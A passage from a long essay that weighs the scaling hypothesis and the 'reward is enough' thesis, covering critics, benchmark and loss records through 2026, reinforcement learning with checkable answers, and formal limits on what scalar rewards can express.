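- The data must contain patterns at every level of difficulty, so that a larger model still has something to learn, but not so much noise that the patterns disappear.
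- The architecture must be able to represent those patterns and pass a useful training signal through all its layers.
- The method that adjusts the weights must remain stable over months of training.
- Tens of thousands of processors must work together with few errors. A small bug that lets a model see part of the answer may do no harm in a small model and ruin a large one.

Much of this doesn't count against Gwern's hypothesis, which concerned what would happen after people had found an architecture that scales. Inventions made before 2020 are part of its starting point. Later ones count against it if growth would have stopped without them, which is probably true of some. Patel and Han mention mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, and FlashAttention, a faster way of running a transformer's central operation. FlashAttention dates from 2022, and engineers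 developed mixture-of-experts designs much further after 2020. A defender could call both refinements of a known kind of model, and it is hard to separate refinements from new inventions.

### The doubters

Gary Marcus has argued since at least *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that neural networks need symbolic methods alongside them. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022), he wrote that the scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, not laws of nature, and that predicting words does not measure the deep comprehension that general intelligence would need. Both points are correct. But the title was also a forecast that progress would stall, and models have improved enormously since then.

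In March 2025 Yann LeCun said that there was no way simply enlarging language models would lead to human-level AI. His case rests partly on comparing the amount of information in text with the amount a child sees. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, which makes around $10^{14}$ bytes. That is about as much as all the text a large language model trains on, which would take a person many thousands of years to read. The byte counts exaggerate what the child learns from, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical.

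The computer scientist Sara Hooker makes a more empirical objection in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). She points to many small models that outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and concludes that the relation between computing power and performance is uncertain and changing. These examples show that size alone is a poor guide to ability when training methods differ. But they are compatible with the scaling laws, which describe how larger models perform better when the methods are the same.

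Sutskever's doubts attracted more attention, because he had done as much as anyone to make scaling the standard approach. In December 2024 he told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power was growing but there was only one internet to train on. In November 2025 he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to an "age of research", this time with big computers. He did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, mainly because models generalize much worse than people do, and he thought nobody yet knew how to fix this by scaling further.

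Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has at times seemed to believe the scaling hypothesis and at other times to doubt it. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), he wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the gains had continued over many orders of magnitude. At the launch of GPT-5 that August, he said that the model was still missing something important because it could not keep learning after its release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him in November 2026 calling the company's loss figures its most important publication in a while. By then Altman hoped that laboratories would agree on common limits for pretraining, which would make little sense if pretraining had stopped producing results.

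### The record to December 2026

Tests that are easy for people and hard for models had been some of the doubters' best evidence. In François Chollet's ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker has to work out the rule behind a few examples of coloured grids. In ARC-AGI-3, the test-taker plays small games without instructions, all of which people could solve.

| Test | Early score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
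| ARC-AGI-2 | o3: 3% (May 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Leading models: under 1% (March 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2: 79%; GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, set-up adapted for OpenAI's models | – | GPT-6.2 Astra: 100% |

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, verified the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude's score comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), a review of that model. GPT-6.2 Astra gained almost 30 points from a change in the software around it, a gain that no measure of the model's size would capture.

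METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, most of them in software. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

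Outsiders have checked these estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

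Performance on tests also exceeds performance at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from test scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about research tasks inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Work inside a company is messier and harder to score than a test, so part of the difference may come from how people measured success, but a factor of 33 is too large to dismiss. METR's own update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations designed by models to be useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

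In mathematics, AI has produced results beyond what most experts could do. Palazzolo reported in *How OpenAI Beat Math* that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers containing AI-made solutions to problems from many areas of mathematics. The same month AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. In November researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

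Models with these abilities still fail at simple things. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, the average fell to 86%. This stricter score matters more for work done without supervision. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the mistakes, and longer reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

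These systems are much closer to general intelligence than any earlier ones, and anyone who predicted in 2022 that progress would stall was wrong. Whether their success confirms the scaling hypothesis depends on what produced it.

### OpenAI's loss record

Until late 2026, the leading laboratories rarely published the loss of their large models. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's figures. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most methods used to build AI systems only harness intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a predictor on a very large dataset. On this view, the pretrained model's loss is the best single measure of progress.

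OpenAI reports log-perplexity on a fixed set of its own program code that the models had not trained on. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token in nats (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. These values correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

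In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give factors from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

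Under a standard scaling law, this shouldn't happen if computing power grows by the same factor every year. The loss would then fall by the same percentage each year, so each drop would be slightly smaller than the last. A floor such as Chinchilla's 1.69 would make the slowdown stronger. So either computing power grew far faster than before, or something else improved.

The timing of the fall is more surprising than its size. With the 2020 exponent of 0.05, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times the computing power. The largest training runs were growing roughly fourfold a year up to 2024, and at that rate a 37-fold increase takes about two and a half years, less than the time since GPT-4. This comparison is rough, because the exponent comes from web text and OpenAI measured code, but it suggests that ordinary growth could explain much of the fall if it had been spread evenly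 over 2023 to 2026. Instead, nearly all of it came in 2026. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, except for the larger GPT-4.5.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation based on OpenAI's history. The company had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, it solved its problems and trained a model that combined two years of accumulated research, then used computing power that had been waiting for it. On this account the steep part of the curve is mostly catching up. Anthropic's figures, published on December 4, fit the account fairly well. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, and that it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes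 of the curves are comparable.

Part of the shape may also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, the same total surprise is spread over fewer of them, and the average per token goes up. This could have hidden some progress after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the whole shape might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

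None of this can yet test a scaling law directly. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computing power used in training instead of the date, but OpenAI has not published that.

### Size, better methods and reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect any training that comes afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, accepts this limitation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but emphasizes that it doesn't depend on the second stage of training.

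Epoch AI combines many test scores into one index of capability. The best score on the index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and the change roughly coincides with the first models trained to reason at length. OpenAI's loss was almost flat for most of this period, so falling loss can't explain OpenAI's share of the acceleration. But Epoch AI notes that three other things changed within a few months: developers used more reinforcement learning, models wrote out their reasoning, and models used more computing power to answer each question. Progress did not accelerate on another measure, which allowed models only five attempts at a program and no outside tools. Reinforcement learning had not concentrated on that kind of task, which suggests that models gain most on the kinds of task they are trained on.

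In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how fast the capability scores of open-weight reasoning models rise over time when the loss of the underlying model stays the same. The estimate is 52% of the rate at which the best open models improve overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. So roughly half of the recent progress in these models would have happened without any better prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models.

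The other half, the fall in loss itself, is also partly due to better data and methods. Patel and Han trained small models with the public methods and public data collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, in all combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had the same effect as 12 times the computing power, and better models and training methods had the same effect as 3.7 times. The two gains were largely independent, so together they equaled about 44 times the computing power. In 2019 the standard collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025 the best collections covered the whole internet, and a trained filter selected the most useful pages.

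These models were tiny, each using at most $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, nearly 60,000 times fewer than Chinchilla. Patel and Han think that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything, while improvements in the models matter more because they make larger training runs possible. Estimates for the field as a whole are higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three, which imply that the computing power needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. Halving every eight months reduces it by a factor of about 500 over six years. The gap between 44 and 500 suggests how hard it is to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger size.

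The separation between method and computing power may also be partly artificial. A method that helps only in large models shows no benefit in a small experiment, and extra computing power is wasted without the method. When the effects of two factors multiply, there is no single correct way to divide the result between them.

AI systems now contribute to AI progress themselves. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and thought that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the change. Anthropic had most of the informative evidence removed before publication, so outsiders can't check this. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist proposes a simpler cause. OpenAI's rate of progress doubled once, in 2024,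 when it introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic's one doubling, in late 2025, may be the same improvement arriving later.

Supporters of the scaling hypothesis can point out that reinforcement learning also improves with more computing power, as does letting a model reason for longer. Both are general methods that exploit computation, so the record of 2025 and 2026 would count as a success for Sutton's lesson. But the hypothesis of 2020 was that larger versions of the models that existed then would be enough. In the years when loss barely moved, OpenAI made rapid progress because its researchers had found something else to scale. Nobody knows whether they had to, since nobody has tested a pretrained model alone at a far larger size.

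Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once OpenAI's models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. His forecast is more specific than those of most supporters of scaling, but he doesn't name the abilities, so it will be hard to tell whether it has come true.

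## Reward as the source of all abilities

Lower loss can't explain all the recent progress in language models, and much of the rest came from reinforcement learning. The idea that rewards can produce complicated behaviour is older than AI. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. The cats got out by accident at first, then gradually learned to escape faster. Thorndike concluded that animals repeat actions that have led to satisfying results.

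### Behaviourism and Chomsky's review

Behaviourism, the leading school of American psychology for much of the first half of the twentieth century, built a general theory on this kind of learning. Behaviourists wanted to explain the actions of people and animals through their surroundings and past experience, without referring to thoughts. B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist, worked mostly with rats and pigeons. He studied reinforcement, meaning any consequence that makes an action more frequent. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957) he extended the theory to language. In his account, for example, a child learns to say "water" when thirsty because somebody then brings water.

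The linguist Noam Chomsky reviewed the book in 1959 and argued that Skinner's terms had a precise meaning in the laboratory but not outside it. If someone looked at a painting and said "Dutch", Skinner would attribute the word to some subtle property of the painting. If the person instead said that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low, Skinner would name a different property. He could identify the cause only after hearing the words, so the theory could not predict what the person would say. The term "reinforcement" was just as vague, because Skinner allowed speakers to reinforce themselves and writers to be reinforced by readers they would never meet. Chomsky added that children learn to speak without careful correction by adults.

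In a conversation published as AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton answered part of this criticism by saying that behaviourists had ruled out talk of what happens inside the mind, while AI researchers study it. His answer doesn't address Chomsky's complaint that a theory of reward can fit any behaviour after the fact.

### From the reward hypothesis to "Reward is enough"

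Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is that maximizing the expected total of a numerical reward covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes".

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Sutton and a fourth colleague, all at DeepMind, proposed that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" by an agent in its environment. This thesis is more ambitious than the reward hypothesis because it concerns the abilities an agent needs to pursue a goal, not whether someone can write down that goal as a reward.

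The main example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel whose only reward is not being hungry. To keep hunger low all year, it has to recognize good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them and remember the places. It may also need to mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. The squirrel doesn't need a separate goal for perception, memory or social intelligence, because getting food already requires all of them.

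Silver and colleagues thought that the choice of reward might hardly matter. An agent that earned a point for every round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery and perhaps found a company. In their view, general intelligence would develop from one reward in a world varied enough to require many subgoals.

The paper makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The hypothesis, which concerns the problem, is that an agent that did very well in such a world would need these abilities, whether or not anybody knows how to build one. The conjecture, which concerns a method, is that powerful agents learning by trial and error in complex environments will acquire the abilities in practice. Sutton made the same distinction to AIhub: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." Silver and colleagues gave no guarantee of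 how fast agents would acquire the abilities and accepted that learning fails in some environments. Their evidence was AlphaZero, programs that played Atari games and robots that had learned to grasp objects, all of which they called far narrower than natural intelligence.

The argument for the hypothesis is plausible but incomplete. It assumes that the world offers no easy way to a high reward. It also allows an agent to have knowledge it did not learn itself. A newborn gazelle has to run from a lion before it has had time to learn about lions, so evolution must have supplied that knowledge. Silver and colleagues expected designers to supply such knowledge to artificial agents where necessary.

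### Goals that reward cannot express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the older hypothesis mathematically in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Two of them, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, had also co-written "Reward is enough". The paper considers ordinary (Markov) reward functions, which depend only on the current situation and action. In its simplest example of a goal that no such function captures, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction but may choose which.

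A smaller version shows the difficulty. An agent visits room 1 and then room 2, and presses a red or a green button in each. Either colour is fine, as long as it is the same in both rooms. The reward function assigns a number to each button in each room.

| Room 1 | Room 2 | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Yes | $r_1+r_2$ |
| Green | Green | Yes | $g_1+g_2$ |
| Red | Green | No | $r_1+g_2$ |
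| Green | Red | No | $g_1+r_2$ |

The two acceptable totals add up to $r_1+r_2+g_1+g_2$, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The designer therefore can't choose numbers that make both acceptable totals higher than both unacceptable ones.

Adding memory solves this problem, because the designer can reward a match if the agent's description of its situation in room 2 includes the button it pressed in room 1. The limit therefore applies only to rewards without memory, but it also arises outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and nearly always found some that no Markov reward could single out. They also proved that a goal may be expressible in each of several environments but not by one reward function that works in all of them, so a designer who doesn't know where the agent will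 operate may be unable to specify the goal.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis is true. They treated a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them. A Markov reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- **Completeness.** For any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
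- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal indifference.** An experience can shrink the difference in value between two possible futures by a fixed factor, but can't reverse which is better.

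The value $u$ of an experience $t$ followed by a history $h$ is then

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for $t$ and $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which it shrinks whatever follows. The button task fails the last condition, because red is better in room 2 after red and worse after green. Without that condition, the other four still guarantee a reward, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

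Completeness is also open to doubt. A reward function has to put different goods on one scale, but Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, ask how anyone would do this for a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. They also point out that some philosophers think values such as happiness and justice can't be compared at all.

These results weaken the reward hypothesis more than they weaken "Reward is enough". A squirrel whose single goal can be expressed as a reward could develop every ability on the list, even if many other goals could not be expressed that way. The results matter for general intelligence if people want to direct the finished agent towards one of those other goals.

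### One number or several

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that maximizing reward may produce intelligence but deny that the reward can be a single number. Animals need food, water, safety and company, and a self-driving car has to balance speed, energy and the risk of hurting people. Silver and colleagues had already argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. But some reasonable compromises can't be reached with any choice of weights.

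| Driving style | Safety points | Speed points |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 0 |
| Reckless | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

If safety has weight $w$ and speed has weight $1-w$, the careful style scores $10w$, the reckless one $10(1-w)$ and the balanced one 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights gives the balanced style the highest score, even if the passengers would much prefer it.

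A designer can avoid this by combining the points differently, for instance by making the reward the smaller of the two totals at the end of the journey. The balanced style then gets 4 and the others get nothing. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley describe two drawbacks in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. The agent gets no feedback until the end, which slows learning, and if outcomes are partly random, it has to track both running totals to choose well. They ask why an agent that already knows both totals shouldn't learn from them directly.

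A reward calculated after each journey still can't express one kind of preference. Tossing a coin between careful and reckless driving gives an average of 5 points on both scales, more than balanced driving, so somebody who cared about the smaller of the two averages would choose the coin toss. Bowling and colleagues would reply that this preference breaks independence, because careful and reckless driving are equally bad by this person's standard, so a coin toss between them should be just as bad. That reply is convincing for a single passenger. A company with a thousand cars could sensibly care about averages, but it should then reward the performance of the whole fleet, which one number can describe.

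A single reward also cannot always express strict priorities. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider an agent that treats one outcome as so bad that no benefit justifies even the smallest extra chance of it, which violates the continuity axiom. If the agent's other preferences are well behaved, it needs exactly two numbers to rank its options. It compares the probability of staying safe first, and uses expected reward only to break ties. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves more broadly that several standard ways of handling multiple objectives, including strict priority and maximizing whichever objective is doing worst, have no equivalent single Markov reward except in trivial cases.

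Hardly anyone's priorities are that strict in practice. A robot that followed such a rule would give up any amount of useful work to reduce the risk of an accident by one in a trillion. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty also leads to the same best behaviour as a strict priority, although it ranks some inferior behaviours differently.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several reward signals together can single out any set of fixed behaviours, which one signal can't always do. In the button task, for instance, there could be two signals. One would add a point for green in room 1 and subtract a point for green in room 2, and the other would do the opposite. The acceptable behaviours are those for which neither total is negative.

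Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that no single chemical or region in the brain seems to carry a universal reward, and that food is worth more to a hungry animal. The changing value of food is weak evidence against a single reward, because such a reward can also depend on how hungry the animal is. Silver and colleagues' account leaves room for this, since they count the agent's body as part of its environment.

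The best reply to the whole objection is that an agent can do only one thing at a time, so something has to settle the trade-off. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley say that their preferred agents turn the separate signals into one value before acting, so the disagreement is about where the signals are combined. Combining them inside the agent lets it adapt quickly when priorities change and explain which objective it sacrificed. Those are good reasons to build agents that way, but they don't show that an agent with a single reward could not become intelligent. Vamplew and colleagues concede that such an agent could develop knowledge, imitation and at least simple language, and might even create several internal rewards for itself, as evolution did in animals. They also report that Sutton, who went much further in the other direction, told them after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as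 a multiobjective problem".

### Could the thesis fail?

A thesis about reward may also be trivially true, because nothing could count against it. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called this one "so vague as to be almost meaningless". Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) mocked it as a "reductio ad lucrum", a reduction to profit. A commenter on the forum post by Vamplew and colleagues observed that the same arguments would support a "physics-is-enough" hypothesis, since everything an intelligent animal does also obeys physics.

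Silver and colleagues saw part of the problem. They acknowledged that for any behaviour, someone can invent a reward that the behaviour maximizes. They therefore made the stronger claim that the abilities appear even when the reward wasn't designed to produce them. This claim is substantive because it predicts that capable learners with very different rewards, in the same rich world, would end up with similar abilities.

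But the hypothesis may be impossible to refute. Bacteria have reproduced under natural selection for more than three billion years without developing language, even though Silver and colleagues count reproductive success as a possible reward. A defender can say that bacteria are too simple to maximize reward well, or that their surroundings don't require language. If both answers are always available, no missing ability can disprove the hypothesis, and Chomsky's objection to Skinner applies again. Sutton came close to accepting this when he told AIhub that anything with a general computational ability to maximize reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

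The bacteria also show how much an agent's abilities depend on its environment and its own design. Undated lecture slides about the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough* and hosted on McGill University's computer science website, have the subtitle "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough". Precup teaches at McGill, but the slides don't name the lecturer, so the suggestion may not be hers. The subtitle improves on the title by adding interaction and allowing goals that aren't numbers. The slides also say that most environments in reinforcement learning research are definitely not rich enough to test the claim.

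The conjecture about learning agents is easier to test than the hypothesis. The conjecture is wrong if powerful learners in rich environments don't develop broad abilities.

### Training on answers that a program can check

The largest practical trial so far has been in language models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1 and a simpler version, R1-Zero. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training a model, already pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, on problems whose answers a program could check, mostly in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers, and showed it no worked solutions at this stage.

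For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and training compares each one with the rest of the group. An answer with reward $r_i$ gets the score

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training then makes every token in answers with positive scores more likely and every token in answers with negative scores less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

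On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's success rate with one try rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although it was not directly rewarded for either. "Reward is enough" predicts this kind of result, in which useful habits appear because they help to earn a simple reward. R1-Zero's answers also mixed languages and were hard to read. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added training on several thousand examples of readable reasoning before the reinforcement learning, and another round of training on selected answers after it.

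The formula also shows that the method depends on the model already solving the problem some of the time. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a 15% chance of at least one success in a group of 16. At one in a million, the chance is 0.0016%. A network with random weights would practically never write a correct solution to a competition problem, so the method can't start there. AlphaZero could start from random weights because when two equally bad players meet, one of them often wins anyway. Language models need pretraining first, so that some of their answers are correct.

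### New abilities or old ones

Researchers still dispute whether this training adds abilities or brings out those from pretraining. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that the original models caught up with the trained ones when they had hundreds of tries. They also found that the original models already gave a fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. By contrast, training a model to copy a stronger model's answers did extend the range of problems it could solve.

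Rulin Shao and colleagues at the University of Washington trained a mathematical model from Alibaba's Qwen family with random rewards. Its score on a standard set of problems rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do. The effect mostly disappeared in models from other families, so the result is more a warning about experiments with Qwen than a general law.

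Critics of Yue's study questioned its use of many tries per problem. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore counted a correct answer only if another model judged the reasoning to be correct too. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on the AIME however many tries both had. This correction is fair, although it relies on a model's judgment of the reasoning.

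Lifan Yuan and colleagues ran a cleaner test using functions that rearranged strings of letters. They invented the functions and gave them meaningless names, so pretraining could not have covered them. They first taught a model each function separately, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. The model then solved some problems that required longer combinations than those in its training. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same two-function problems didn't have this effect.

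Yuan's result suggests a way to reconcile the findings. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in ways it has never practised, but only if it already has the separate skills. The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 can't have been copied from the training text, but they too may consist of known techniques in new combinations, as many human proofs do. For users, a new combination of old skills is effectively a new ability. But the claim that reward is enough depends heavily on where the old skills came from, and language models learned them mostly by predicting what people had written.

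### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord estimated in 2025 how much reinforcement learning with checkable answers gains from additional computing power. One of his arguments is that it yields thousands to perhaps a million times less information than pretraining for the same amount of computation. In pretraining, a model learns something from every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write tens of thousands of tokens and then receive at most one bit of information, which is whether the result was right. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, the average is 0.08 bits.

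The comparison is arithmetically correct, but some bits are more useful than others. Many of the bits in pretraining are about details such as which of two adjectives a writer preferred. One bit about whether a long proof works may be more useful than thousands of those.

Ord also used charts that OpenAI had published with its first reasoning models to estimate that raising a score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times the computing power if the model used it for longer reasoning, and about 10,000 times if OpenAI used it for reinforcement learning. Matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. Laboratories could manage the early increases because reinforcement learning had been a tiny part of total training. Once it uses as much computing power as pretraining, another tenfold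 increase makes the whole training run use 5.5 times as much. Ord therefore thought that the gains available for little extra computing power were nearly over.

Reinforcement learning has since done better than that forecast. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed until early 2026, but its models continued to improve quickly. This doesn't refute Ord's estimate of the slope, because the charts cover one method, and methods changed. In October 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, mostly at Meta, published a study that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They found that performance rises along an S-shaped curve to a ceiling, and that some changes to the method raise the ceiling while others only help a model reach it sooner. Properly updating Ord's figures would require knowing how much the leading laboratories now spend on reinforcement learning and how much of the improvement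 came from longer reasoning and better software around the models.

### The "Era of Experience"

Silver and Sutton renewed their claim in the April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that AI had nearly exhausted what it could learn from human data and that agents would soon learn mainly from their own experience, which would eventually far exceed what people had written. "Reward is enough" had already made the underlying point that a large dataset about squirrels gathering nuts would hardly show anybody how to build a nut harvester.

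They expected four changes. Agents would learn over months or years instead of in short conversations. They would act in the world through computers and instruments, not just exchange text with a user. They would reason in whatever way suits them, which might not resemble human language. Their rewards would come from measured results instead of from a person's opinion in advance. For example, if a person rewards an agent for a cake after reading only the recipe, the agent can learn only what that person already believes about cakes. If the person eats the cake and reports how it tasted, the agent can learn something new.

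Their best example was AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated around 100 million more by working with a proof checker. But AlphaProof therefore didn't learn from reward alone, and the checker gave it a reliable reward, which is hard to get for most work.

The renewed claim is more modest than the old one about what the reward can be. The 2021 version suggested that a reward for something as simple as collecting pebbles might be enough to produce general intelligence. In 2025 Silver and Sutton proposed that a neural network combine many measurements, such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels, into a reward and adjust it according to whether the user was satisfied. This includes much of what Vamplew and colleagues had asked for, although the agent still receives a single number. Under this proposal, people also keep supplying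 part of the goal.

Silver has since founded a company to pursue the idea. The most direct test would be to place an agent with no human text in a rich world with a simple reward, and see whether it develops language and reasoning that it can use on unfamiliar tasks. No one has built such an agent, and a failure would be hard to interpret, because the computing power might have been too small. A more practical test would start with a pretrained model, stop adding human data, and let it learn from results for a year. Continued improvement, including on kinds of work for which it had never been rewarded, would be strong evidence for the claim. It would be evidence against the claim if the gains levelled off or stayed close to the rewarded tasks, as Epoch AI's comparison of recent models suggests they often do. The test should include work such as running a small business, where results come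 late and depend partly on luck, because reinforcement learning has already been shown to work when programs that check proofs and code provide a quick and reliable reward.

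## Why the claims persuaded people, and how their critics fared

Five forms of argument recur across the seven cases. Each is sometimes reasonable, which helps explain why capable people relied on it. One is to reason from a program's success at particular tasks to a theory of all intelligence. Silver and colleagues did this in 2021 with programs that had mastered Go and Atari games, and Simon had done much the same in 1957 with a program that proved theorems in logic.

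### Five arguments that recur

People have often treated a theorem about what is possible as a plan for achieving it. Logicists could point to Gödel's proof that first-order logic has complete proof rules, and Hutter to proofs that AIXI is optimal. Neither result limits the computation to a practical amount. An existence proof can still be a good reason to keep looking for a practical method. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that messages can cross a noisy channel with almost no errors at any rate below a certain limit, but his proof relied on random codes that nobody could decode in practice. Engineers first came close to the limit with a practical code in 1993. Treating a theorem as a plan is reasonable if the proof supplies a method and shows what resources it needs, or if people accept that finding a method may take decades.

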